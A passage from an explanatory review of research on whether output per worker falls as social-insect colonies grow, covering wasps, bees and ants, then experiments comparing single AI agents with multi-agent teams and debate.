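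Random errors can create a false decline too. The workers in a nest when it is counted are never exactly those that raised its brood, because some have since died, emerged or moved to another nest. A nest that is short of workers that day looks smaller and more productive per worker than it really was, and the reverse is true of a nest with extra workers. If such errors make up a tenth of the variation in the logarithm of colony size, a true exponent of 1 will be estimated as about 0.9.

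Spradbery collected 27 nests of the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*, in England in August 1961. He counted the brood but did not weigh it, and concluded that brood per worker fell steeply as nests grew. Jeanne and colleagues fitted separate lines for eggs and pupae. On those lines, a nest of 1,000 workers has 0.57 eggs per worker and a nest of 2,000 has 0.43, while pupae per worker barely change, from 1.19 to 1.13. Larger nests therefore have more pupae for every egg, and a pupa weighs far more than an egg. When Jeanne and colleagues converted the pupae to mass, the exponent was slightly above 1.

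Kramer's survey of earlier ant studies lists fire ants as a species in which output per worker declines as colonies grow, based on several measures that include brood per worker. Jeanne and colleagues instead used Tschinkel's 1993 figures for the energy content of a colony's daily production relative to the total mass of its workers. Across 89 colonies, size had no significant effect. Fire-ant workers vary greatly in size, so counting individuals is a poor way to measure either the workforce or its output.

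Jeanne and colleagues checked how common this bias is using 28 data sets, from 18 species, that gave output both as a count and as a mass. Using mass raised the exponent in 26 of them. Counting therefore tends to favour Michener's result, though not always. In Clouse's experiment, which used only about ten nests of a Florida paper wasp, larger groups added more offspring per female per day but a smaller mass of offspring.

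Jeanne and colleagues concluded that none of Michener's data sets was compelling evidence for lower efficiency in larger colonies. They also accepted that they could not disprove his explanation, because nobody can now correct the old samples for season or stage, and bias from these may not have produced the decline.

### What 215 data sets show

Jeanne and colleagues then searched for better evidence, mostly from studies published after 1964. Each data set had to compare different colonies at the same stage, exclude colonies that had failed, include at least seven colonies and come from reasonably natural conditions. They kept 90 studies with 215 data sets. The table shows how many data sets had each result.

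| Insects | Species | Output per member falls | No significant effect | Output per member rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-founding wasps | 16 | 33 | 23 | 3 |
| Sweat bees and one related species | 14 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Small bees that nest in stems | 16 | 7 | 28 | 11 |
| Ants | 24 | 12 | 27 | 6 |
| Honey bee | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Bumble bees | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Swarm-founding wasps | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
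| Yellowjackets | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 80 | 72 | 113 | 30 |

The apparent support for Michener depends on two groups, independent-founding wasps and sweat bees. Declines outnumber rises by 72 to 30 overall, but without those groups there are 23 of each. *Michener’s group-size paradox in cooperatively breeding birds* (2024) still calls the insect evidence "contradictory".

A rise in this table may cover only a very small range of group sizes. In seven of the 11 rises among stem-nesting bees, output per female stopped increasing between two and five females, and in most of those seven it then fell. These bees do better in a small group than alone, but they wouldn't necessarily do better still in a large one.

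Differences in method may also matter as much as differences between species. Output per worker rose with colony size in two of the bumble bee species that Webb studied, fell in a Canadian species and showed no trend in a Swiss one. Webb may have missed small colonies in the field. The Canadian researchers started their colonies in the laboratory, where queens too weak to found a nest in the wild may have bred.

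In honey bees, whether larger colonies produce less per worker depends on which output is measured. In 2012 Juliana Rangel and Thomas Seeley reported on 12 colonies that they had started with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 workers. After about 19 days, the larger colonies had built less comb per worker for raising workers, which is consistent with Michener, but more for raising males, which goes against him. The amounts of brood and honey per worker showed no significant trend.

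### The average exponent

A tally gives a sample of eight colonies the same weight as a sample of 450. Jeanne and colleagues therefore put 163 of the data sets into two meta-analyses, which combine results statistically and account for sample size. They also allowed for the dependence between data sets from the same or related species.

An exponent of 1 would mean that output per member does not change with colony size. The average exponent was 0.95 overall and 0.99 for the groups with large colonies, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.10 for the latter. At 0.95, a colony ten times the size of another produces 89% as much per member. At 0.99 it produces 98% as much, and the ends of the interval correspond to 78% and 126%.

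For groups with large colonies, the result is therefore good evidence against an average decline as steep as the exponent of 0.8 used in earlier examples, which would give 63%. It does not rule out a mild decline or a mild rise. If random errors made up a twentieth of the variation in recorded colony size, they would lower a true exponent of 1 to about 0.95, which is the overall figure.

These averages come from studies with widely varying results, so they are a poor guide to any one species. An average near 1 could mean that colony size rarely matters, or that it helps some species and harms others. The equal numbers of rises and declines outside the two exceptional groups suggest that at least some of the variation is real.

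### Paper wasps and sweat bees

The decline is most convincing in independent-founding wasps. Twelve of the 59 data sets cover the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* in Italy, Spain, Germany and Massachusetts, and output per female fell in ten of them. One of the ten is the Spanish sample in which Grinsted and Field found that each extra wasp added less to the nest. The data came from several research teams working in different places, and they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

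Even so, part of the decline may come from what researchers measured and when. In one Italian sample, larger groups had fewer cells and less nest and brood mass per founding female after a week. After a month, they still had fewer cells per female, but the mass per female no longer fell with group size. In the American wasp *P. annularis*, larger founding groups had fewer cells per female at the end of the founding stage, but the difference had disappeared by autumn.

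A Japanese study of *P. chinensis* measured the mass of males and future queens per worker at the end of the season, which is close to what Michener wanted to know. It also found a decline, in 12 colonies. Jeanne and colleagues caution that these females often compete to breed, so a decline need not mean that large groups are bad at organising work.

The evidence for a decline in sweat bees is weaker than the count of 16 declines to 4 rises suggests. Thirteen of the declines come from two species, *Megalopta genalis* and *Halictus ligatus*. Nobody had run a statistical test on the six from *H. ligatus*, and Jeanne and colleagues judged their direction from the published figures. They describe the decline in sweat bees only as a possibility.

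In an experiment in Switzerland, Brand and Chapuisat removed single helpers from nests of another sweat bee, *Halictus scabiosae*, and estimated how many males and future queens each helper would have added. In nests with one to three helpers, each added 0.72 on average. Males and future queens are heavier than helpers, so each helper added nearly her own weight in offspring. In nests with more than three helpers, each extra helper added less.

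### Ants without a queen

Among ants, 12 data sets show a decline, 27 show no significant effect and 6 show a rise. This is only weak evidence that declines are more common than rises, because if the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The six rises contradict Kramer's survey of earlier studies, which found no ant species with a rise, although two of the six come from the same species, the Florida harvester ant (one for seeds and one for fat).

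The tally includes 11 of the 12 samples from Kramer and colleagues. They had already converted their counts to mass, using average weights for workers, males and queens, so the bias from counting individuals is unlikely to explain much of their declines. Jeanne and colleagues left out nests that had no queen when they reanalysed the data. Such a nest may be an outpost of a larger colony, so its brood would be a poor measure of what a colony of that size can produce.

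| Ant and site | Exponent in the thesis (95% interval) | Output per worker without queenless nests |
|---|---|---|
| *Leptothorax acervorum* | 0.73 (0.54 to 0.93) | No significant effect |
| *Leptothorax muscorum* | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.79) | Falls |
| *Myrmica punctiventris* | 0.47 (0.18 to 0.76) | No significant effect |
| *Temnothorax crassispinus*, Abensberg | 0.99 (0.74 to 1.23) | No significant effect |
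| *T. crassispinus*, Regensburg | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.19) | Rises |
| *T. longispinosus*, New York | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) | Falls |
| *T. longispinosus*, West Virginia | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.91) | Falls |
| *T. nylanderi*, Sommerhausen South | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.95) | No significant effect |
| *T. nylanderi*, second Sommerhausen site | 0.89 (0.77 to 1.02) | No significant effect |
| *T. americanus* (slave-maker), New York | 0.80 (0.46 to 1.15) | No significant effect |
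| *T. americanus* (slave-maker), West Virginia | 0.69 (0.33 to 1.06) | No significant effect |

Six of these 11 samples originally showed a clear decline. Without the queenless nests, only three did, and one sample showed a rise. Some of the change may be because a decline is harder to detect with fewer nests. This explanation is less likely for *T. nylanderi* at Sommerhausen South, where 453 of about 700 nests remained.

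Two of the three remaining declines are in *T. longispinosus*, whose colonies Kramer and colleagues found spread over several nests. Removing queenless nests does not fully solve that problem, because a colony with its queen in one nest may have uncounted workers in others.

### Weak points in the synthesis

The most common result in the tally is "no significant effect", which can leave a wide range of effects possible. For the West Virginia slave-makers, for example, the thesis gives an interval of 0.33 to 1.06, which means that a colony ten times the size of another could produce anywhere from 21% to 115% as much per worker. Jeanne and colleagues had only 18 colonies left in that sample after removing queenless nests, and they scored it as no effect. Because of results like this, their meta-analyses are more informative than the tally.

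Few of the studies were designed to measure efficiency. Some were about how ants choose a new home, or how many ants an invasive species needs to establish itself. Jeanne and colleagues admit they took a "somewhat liberal view" of what to include, and they call some of the measures of output only marginally valid.

The evidence also comes mostly from small groups. Independent-founding wasps, sweat bees and stem-nesting bees supply 145 of the 215 data sets, mostly from nests with fewer than 20 females. Evidence on colonies of many thousands comes mainly from honey bees and a few ants, so the conclusion about very large colonies is based on far fewer than the full 80 species.

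Leaving out failed colonies also affects the result. Jeanne and colleagues excluded them to keep efficiency separate from survival, which assumes that a colony's efficiency has little to do with its chance of failing. They call this assumption plausible in one part of the paper and unlikely to hold in another. The exclusion exaggerates the decline if inefficient small colonies fail more often, which would make the case against Michener stronger than it looks, but it hides a decline if inefficient large colonies fail more often. For stem-nesting bees, where broodless nests are common, Jeanne and colleagues ran the meta-analysis both with and without those nests.

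Robert Jeanne was also not neutral, because he had argued since the 1990s that Michener's decline did not hold in swarm-founding wasps. Three of the 2022 review's five authors, moreover, had written the 2006 reply by Bouwma and colleagues, and all six data sets on swarm-founding wasps come from their own experiments. The review scores two of the six as rises in output per worker. Both come from the 1996 *Polybia* study, even though the effect in that study disappeared without two very large colonies.

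Jeanne and colleagues also used their judgement to decide which sampling periods were too long, which experiments were too unnatural and which colonies to remove before reanalysing other people's data. Not all of these choices helped their case. Grinsted and Field cite an earlier wasp study in which output rose in proportion to group size or faster. Jeanne and colleagues left out hover wasp studies of this kind because the colonies were probably at different stages. They also included two declines from Jeanne's own 1972 work on an independent-founding wasp.

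Jeanne and colleagues present the review as a preliminary test of Michener's claim within species, and they don't try to explain why efficiency differs between species. They also couldn't combine all of a honey-bee colony's output into one measure. For example, making a kilogram of beeswax takes about 6.25 kilograms of honey, but that figure doesn't include the time and energy the bees spend building the comb.

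## 2022 to 2026: conditions under which extra workers add more or less

By 2022 the evidence was against a general decline in output per worker as colonies grow, but the meta-analysis found more variation between data sets than chance would explain. How much an extra worker adds depends partly on timing, because a worker who joins early can help raise other workers.

### Early helpers raise more helpers

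Di Pietro and colleagues collected 20 nests of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus* in June 2022, just as the first workers were emerging. They left all the new workers in six nests, removed about 25% from eight and about 50% from the other six. They stopped when a nest began producing males and future queens. They wanted to imitate an early stage in the evolution of social life, when some daughters stayed to help and others left to breed alone. Eight nests failed, at similar rates in the three groups, leaving four in each group for the analysis.

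Output per worker did not change detectably with colony size, but the number of males and future queens rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters who stayed. The table shows how both can be true, assuming that every adult raises two daughters in each of two rounds, then two males or future queens in a third, and that nobody dies.

| Daughters who stay | Adults at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Reproductives raised | Reproductives per adult |
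|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

Increasing the share of daughters who stay to help from none to half adds six reproductives, and increasing it from half to all adds ten, although no adult works better. If all the daughters stay, one who joins in the first round accounts for six reproductives, because she also raises two more helpers. One who joins in the second round accounts for two.

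Di Pietro and colleagues modelled the same process in continuous time. If *W* is the number of workers and *p* the share of daughters who stay, then until the nest switches to reproductives

d*W*/d*t* = *bp*(*W* + 1) − *μW*

The 1 is the founding female, *b* is the number of young each adult adds per day (0.094), and *μ* is the workers' daily death rate (0.052). With these values, a nest that keeps half its daughters has about 3 workers at the switch and then raises about 6 reproductives. A nest that keeps three-quarters has 10 workers and raises 16 reproductives, and one that keeps them all has 38 and raises 55. The curve is steep because workers die faster than they replace themselves unless *p* is above *μ*/*b*, or about 55%.

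The real wasps had less time to compound their numbers than the equation allows. Di Pietro and colleagues take a generation to be 39 days, and the nests switched to producing reproductives about 30 days after the first workers emerged. An egg laid when the first worker emerged would therefore become an adult only after the switch. Early workers could still add to the workforce by speeding up the growth of brood already in the nest, but the model assumes their help takes effect at once. The model's close fit to the data is weak support for it, because the researchers estimated *b* from the same 12 nests.

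Daughters who leave can have young of their own, so a steep curve alone does not mean that daughters should stay. Di Pietro and colleagues compared staying with leaving in a genetic model, which predicts that a gene for staying can spread even if helpers are no better at raising young than lone mothers. At the growth rate they measured, however, this requires mothers to mate only once and nests to switch to producing reproductives before about 70% of the season has passed, which is roughly when *P. gallicus* switches.

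They also reanalysed the Swiss experiment on the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae*, in which each extra helper added less to output in nests with more than three helpers. When they counted the founding mother as a helper and included nests that failed, output per female stayed constant or rose with the number of females.

### Rivalry over who reproduces

The clearest declines in output per member come from paper wasps, mostly from spring groups in which several females found a nest together. Every female in such a group can lay eggs, but one lays most of them and the others wait in order of rank to replace her. The *P. gallicus* nests instead each had a single mother whose daughters helped her.

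A wasp in this queue has a reason to forage less, because foraging is dangerous and she must survive to inherit the nest. The reason can be stronger in a larger group, where the next owner of the nest would have more offspring. Suppose that hard foraging adds the equivalent of one offspring to the current brood but reduces a wasp's chance of inheriting by 10 percentage points. If she would have 5 offspring as the next owner, foraging reduces her expected offspring from inheriting by 0.5, which is less than the one it adds, so she does better to forage. If she would have 15, the reduction is 1.5 and she does better to stay at home.

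This fits the earlier observation that wasps of a given rank usually work less in larger groups. Jeanne and colleagues also cite studies in which nests with more open conflict grew more slowly. In other studies they cite, removing the queen set off contests to replace her and sharply reduced output.

Grinsted and Field considered other explanations for the diminishing returns in their Spanish wasps. The queen's laying rate was probably not the limit, because queens of this species lay about 2.5 eggs a day and the fastest-growing nest added only 1.63 cells a day. Competition for food or building material was also unlikely, because a wasp that did not join one group would usually join a neighbouring one and use the same surroundings. Groups of closer relatives did not build faster either. Conflict remains a plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. In one earlier study, aggression was no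 more frequent in larger groups, while in another, conflicts tended to escalate more in larger groups.

Sweat bees form dominance hierarchies when they found nests together, while many of the small bees that nest in stems are less aggressive. Output per female declines more often in the sweat bee data, as one would expect if rivalry reduces output, though the comparison is rough. Jeanne and colleagues calculate that the difference would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because most of the sweat bee declines come from just two species.

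### Crowded nests

Bees that nest in hollow stems have a fixed amount of room. Two bees can guard the nest better than one and share the work of preparing it, but more bees may get in the way. Jeanne and colleagues suggest that the benefits and the crowding balance at two or three females, which would explain why output per female often peaks in such small groups.

Rolski, Gruszka and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of space more directly in *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies*. They moved 48 single-queen colonies from acorns into artificial nests of 470, 860 or 1,760 cubic millimetres. After three months, colonies with more workers had invested more in males and future queens, but nest volume had made no significant difference.

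This is a weak test of crowding because the most crowded colonies dropped out. Four of the 16 colonies assigned to the smallest nests never moved in, and another four moved in but did not fit. The remaining eight were smaller on average than the colonies in the other groups, and they produced males but no future queens.

Rolski and colleagues also reported no correlation between colony size and output per worker. They counted new workers, males and queens as output, and gave each queen three times the weight of a worker or male. The correlations were −0.52 in the small nests, −0.44 in the medium ones and −0.36 in the large ones. None was statistically significant, but they acknowledged that the experiment had little statistical power. Even if the true correlation had a magnitude of 0.5, the chance of detecting it would have been only 28% in the small nests and 54% to 58% in the others.

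However, all three correlations are negative, and combining them by a standard method gives −0.42, with a 95% interval of −0.67 to −0.09. The data therefore suggest that larger colonies produced less per worker. Laboratory conditions could be responsible, since every colony had a single queen and apparently received the same size portions of food. In the reanalysed field data from Germany, output per worker in the same species showed no significant change with colony size at one site and rose with it at the other.

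### Longer trips and a limit on laying

A colony with more foragers has to search a larger area. If food is spread evenly around the nest, 100 times as many foragers need 100 times the area, and on average each ant walks ten times as far per trip. The effect on output depends on how much of the trip is spent walking. If an ant spends 10 minutes handling food and 1 minute walking, walking ten times as far lengthens the trip from 11 minutes to 20, and each forager brings home 45% less per hour.

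Campos, Cristín and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic workforce modulation and foraging efficiency in Eusocial insect colonies*, simulated ants that have to find food before they can collect it. When ants wander at random, the time until one reaches a distant item falls only with the logarithm of their number, so 500 searchers find it just 26% sooner than 100. In the simulations, colonies of 500 always had a worse energy balance than colonies of 100. The larger colonies also had to send out a larger share of their workers to break even, and under some conditions they could not break even at all.

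The researchers also filmed four real colonies. One was about 2.5 times the size of another and had six times as many ants out foraging, which fits the prediction. But the number of ants out foraging differed twofold between two colonies of almost equal size, so four colonies cannot establish a trend. Campos and colleagues suggest that the idle workers common in large colonies are a reserve that can go out when food is hard to find.

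The simulated colonies all looked for the same food under the same conditions, regardless of size, which puts larger colonies at a disadvantage. Real colonies can do better by sharing information. *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity* cites studies in which bees from larger colonies flew further, carried heavier loads and brought back more nectar per trip. Longer trips therefore do not always reduce the food collected per forager.

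A limit on the queen's laying caps the colony's total brood. If a queen lays 200 eggs a day and raising each day's eggs takes five workers per egg, 1,000 workers are enough. Further workers add no brood, though they may still add food, defence or a larger nest.

A shortage of eggs can make workers look less efficient than they are. In a 1985 laboratory experiment, fire ant colonies produced 50% more brood per worker than colonies four times as large, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.7. But every colony had one queen, and the researchers warned that her laying rate could have limited brood production in the larger colonies.

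An experiment on Argentine ants found no sign that extra queens remove the decline in brood per worker, as they should if egg laying were always the limit. Among groups of 10 to 300 workers, brood per worker fell as group size increased in those with three or six queens, but not significantly in those with one. The single-queen sample was half the size, so a decline there may have gone undetected, but a shortage of eggs does not explain the decline in the groups with more queens.

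### Specialists and sudden changes

Division of labour can raise output per member even in very small groups. A bee that nests alone has to leave her brood unguarded whenever she forages. If a second bee guards the nest, the first can stay out longer. Jeanne and colleagues cite evidence that the foraging effort of two bees together can be more than double that of one.

In larger colonies, workers can specialise more narrowly. Bumble bees that keep to one kind of flower make fewer mistakes and handle each flower faster. Bumble bee workers vary widely in size, and larger ones tend to forage while smaller ones tend the brood, so a larger colony might match workers to jobs more closely. In one species, though, the range of worker sizes narrowed as colonies grew, and variation in size did not improve how well colonies controlled their temperature or removed their dead. Specialists are also not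 always better at their jobs. In Jeanne's nest-building wasps, large colonies used only 11% less labour to fetch water and pulp, but 45% less on tasks that involved handovers, mostly because waits were shorter.

Some gains appear only when a colony becomes large enough to reorganise its work. Pharaoh's ant colonies with fewer than about 600 to 700 workers search for food without an organised trail, while larger ones follow scent trails. A trail fades unless ants keep renewing it. If the scent lasts ten minutes and each ant renews it once an hour, maintaining the trail takes at least six evenly spaced ants.

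A jump of this kind is easy to miss if a study only includes colonies on one side of it. Suppose each worker produces 1 unit in colonies of up to 600 workers and 1.5 units in colonies of 700 or more. Going from 600 workers to 700 then increases the workforce by 17% and total output by 75%. But a study of colonies of 100 to 500 workers would find a scaling exponent of exactly 1, and so would a study of colonies of 1,000 to 5,000.

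Some ants divide foraging into more jobs in larger colonies. In *Formica cunicularia* colonies of about 100, foragers collect sugary honeydew from aphids and carry it home themselves. In colonies of about 1,000, some foragers collect honeydew, some guard the aphids and others look for new ones. In a related species, colonies of about 100,000 also have workers that only transport honeydew.

Leafcutter ants show why a method may pay only in a large colony. Usually each ant climbs a tree, cuts a piece of leaf and carries it down. In some colonies, a few ants stay in the tree and drop leaves for others to collect. This saves climbing but wastes the leaves that nobody finds. If cutting a piece costs *c*, climbing up and down costs *k*, and the ants recover a share *s* of what they drop, dropping is cheaper when

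*c*/*s* < *c* + *k*

In one study the ants recovered about half the pieces they dropped, so dropping would be worthwhile if cutting took less effort than climbing. Jeanne and colleagues suspect that small colonies would recover a smaller share, but nobody has tested this.

A way of working that suits a large colony can also harm a small one. In a *Polybia occidentalis* colony of only 14 females, Jeanne saw foragers repeatedly return with loads of pulp far too big for the few builders to use, then wait a long time to hand them over. The wasps apparently could not switch to the simpler method, in which each wasp does the whole job.

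Jeanne and colleagues found little direct evidence that specialisation or reorganisation raises a whole colony's output. It is also unclear whether ants change methods because the new method works better in larger colonies or because the old one works worse.

### Honey bees: rising averages, then a plateau

In the older hive data, colonies of 30,000, 45,000 and 60,000 bees stored 1.38, 1.48 and 1.54 times as much honey per bee as colonies of 15,000. In total, they stored 2.76, 4.44 and 6.16 times as much honey as the smallest colonies.

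Each additional 15,000 bees therefore added about the same amount, 1.7 units, while the average output per bee kept growing. One would expect this pattern if every hive needed the work of about 6,000 bees for basic upkeep and could use the rest to gather a surplus. The smaller colonies also raised more brood per bee.

Figures for output per bee are accurate only if the count of bees is accurate. Farrar (1937), who collected the honey data, warned that the usual figure of 5,000 bees to the pound was unreliable for estimating a colony's population.

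Researchers in the 2026 study of hive strength placed hives on electronic scales in Californian almond orchards and in the Italian hills. They measured strength in frames of bees, the number of removable combs covered by bees, and split the hives in each trial at the median strength. The table shows average weight gain per frame, calculated from the published group averages, beside the study's own ratio.

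| Trial | Weaker hives, kg per frame | Stronger hives, kg per frame | Ratio from group averages | Ratio in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds, 2023 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2.63 |
| Almonds, 2024 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.8 | 2.20 |
| Black locust, 2025 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.2 | 1.19 |
| Sweet chestnut, 2025 | 2.19 | 2.70 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The stronger hives gained more per frame in every trial, but in the almond orchards their advantage looks much smaller when calculated from the group averages. The study probably averaged the gain per frame of individual hives, so a tiny hive that gained almost nothing counted as much as a large one.

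The pattern is also less consistent within trials. Across all hives in the 2023 trial, strength did not significantly predict gain per frame. In the black locust trial, it did so only after the researchers excluded two hives with young queens. Those two hives were among the weaker ones but gained the most per frame. The researchers did not assign hives to different strengths, so stronger hives may have been healthier to begin with. The researchers recommend using fewer, stronger hives, and several of them work for BeeHero, a pollination company.

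When food ran short after the 2024 almond bloom, eight hives of different strengths each lost a similar amount of weight, so the stronger ones lost less per frame. This fits the idea that some upkeep, such as keeping the brood warm on cold nights, uses the same amount of food whatever the hive's strength.

Fixed upkeep would make the gain per bee level off while the hive's total kept rising. It therefore cannot explain the plateau described earlier, in which the strongest quarter of hives gained similar totals in most trials. Possible reasons include congestion, which would make foragers wait longer to unload, and large food stores, which might give bees less reason to forage. But each Italian trial had only 10 hives, so the strongest quarter was two or three hives, and the plateau could easily be due to chance.

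### Workers that cost less

Output per worker also depends on the resources needed to produce each worker. In *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) used X-ray scans of 880 insects, nearly all of them ants, from 507 species. A computer program measured how much of each body was cuticle, the hard outer layer, which takes a lot of nitrogen to build. Cuticle made up between 6.6% and 35% of workers' body volume.

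Species with larger colonies tended to have workers with less cuticle for their size, even after the researchers allowed for diet, climate and how closely the species were related. Larger colonies did not seem to depend on smaller workers. A thin cuticle gives a worker less protection, but the material saved could go into raising more workers.

Colonies may grow larger because workers with thin cuticle take fewer resources to produce, or workers in large colonies may need less cuticle because the colony protects them well. Matte and colleagues compared both explanations in 172 species. Models in which thin cuticle led to large colonies fitted slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out the reverse.

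A comparison across species that counts workers treats them as equal inputs, even when some take less material to make. Suppose a worker in a large-colony species takes 20% less material to make than one in a small-colony species and produces 10% less. Output per worker is lower, but output per unit of material is 12.5% higher. If output is measured per day, that advantage would disappear if the large-colony workers also lived only 80% as long. Each day of work would then take as much material as in the small-colony species and produce 10% less.

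## 2024 to 2026: experiments that add AI agents to a team

In 2024, Junyou Li and colleagues reported in *More Agents Is All You Need* that language models got more questions right when many agents answered separately and then voted. Chen Qian and colleagues reported that as networks grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, the gains from adding agents followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

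Since then, researchers have run more controlled tests, in which teams did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. These teams had at most 20 agents, while some developers in 2026 put dozens on a long project. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones now exist.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks. It used nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 before the last two sets were run, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

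All the designs had the same prompts, tools and limit on the total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps available than an agent working alone.

| Design | How the agents work | Turns per task | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 58% |
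| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task as equals over several rounds | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | A lead agent divides up the work and checks the results | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent divides up the work, and the others also message one another | 44.3 | 515% |

Kim and colleagues call the extra turns coordination overhead, but the independent agents sent one another no messages, so most of their 58% overhead was probably duplicated work.

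Single agents and teams had the same limit on steps, but the teams used far more steps. Kim and colleagues also describe the designs as matched on reasoning tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. But single agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid teams and a similar success rate, so the hybrid teams must have used nearly five times as many tokens in total. Any advantage from the extra steps and tokens went to the teams, which makes the evidence for their losses more convincing and the evidence for their gains weaker.

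The next table shows how much the teams' success rates differed from the single agent's. The differences are relative, so a rise from 30% to 45% would count as +50%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team result reported | Worst team result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
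| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The largest gain was 28 percentage points (from 34.9% to 63.1%), and the largest loss was 40 points (from 56.8% to 17.0%). Averaged over all tasks and designs, the teams did almost exactly as well as the single agents.

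The crafting tasks show why dividing up a job can hurt performance. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, because the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. The other two used up steps and added messages to read.

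Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. A single agent working through the same sources one at a time covered each less thoroughly.

Independent teams did worst on five of the six sets. Kim and colleagues report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in these teams, but that figure is an estimate of extra work based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent did.

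### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They got this figure from a statistical model with 20 parameters. In simplified form, the predicted effect of enlarging a team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

*P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the statistical model predicts that adding agents makes results worse. On the software and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt for 15 of 16 combinations of AI model and task set.

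The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The second number, −0.236, is also weaker than it appears. Kim and colleagues call it only suggestive after correcting for the number of effects they tested. They still describe the threshold as their best-supported finding, because a related effect survived the correction. But that effect is positive, and it shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents also do well, which would be expected if some tasks are easier than others.

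With only six sets of tasks, the effect of the single agent's success rate is also hard to separate from the effect of the kind of work. The set with the largest gains was below the threshold but was also easy to divide, while the set with the largest losses was above it but had to be done in order. Single agents succeeded at 62.9% of office work, well above the threshold, yet decentralised teams did better than single agents. On command-line tasks the rate was 34.4%, well below the threshold, yet centralised teams did much worse than single agents.

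Luck can produce a similar pattern. If a single agent has a true success rate of 45%, its score on 20 tasks, the number used for the software and command-line sets, has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If it scores 60% by chance, a team with the same true success rate will probably score lower, and adding agents will seem to have hurt performance. The same team will seem to have helped if the single agent scores 30%.

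*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examines a different weakness in the study by Kim and colleagues, the extent to which it held computing resources equal. The paper reviews nine studies of AI teams and classes this one as matched only on steps. It draws on 18 of the study's comparisons between single agents and centralised teams, all on the software and command-line tasks, although Kim and colleagues describe eight models on each set, which would make 16. The teams were ahead in five of the 18 and averaged 4.2 percentage points behind. Each comparison used 20 tasks, so the average gap was less than one task.

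### More agents or more attempts

A team of five agents makes at least five attempts at a question. If it beats a single agent that had one attempt, the discussion may have helped, or the extra attempts alone may explain the better result.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for testing whether teamwork helps. To show that it does, a team has to beat agents that work separately and use at least as much computation as the team. Separate agents that do as well as the team with no more computation are enough to show that it does not.

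In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time across 14 combinations of model and test. A simple vote among five agents' first answers, without any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. When five agents debated for two rounds, accuracy was only 71.5%, even though the debate used more computation than the vote.

In the five studies that allow both comparisons, teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the nine studies at random, and six were sceptical audits, so these figures do not show how often AI teams fail in general.

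Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on difficult multiple-choice questions. After three rounds, the debaters were right 56.7% of the time and had used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers was right 58.1% of the time and used about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debaters all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so discussion seems to have spread mistakes as well as corrections.

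In another test of the same model, five agents each saw only part of the evidence and had to combine the parts to choose correctly among four options. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

Debate also becomes expensive quickly as the team grows, because every agent reads every other agent's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read only the messages from the previous round, the cost is equivalent to

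*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

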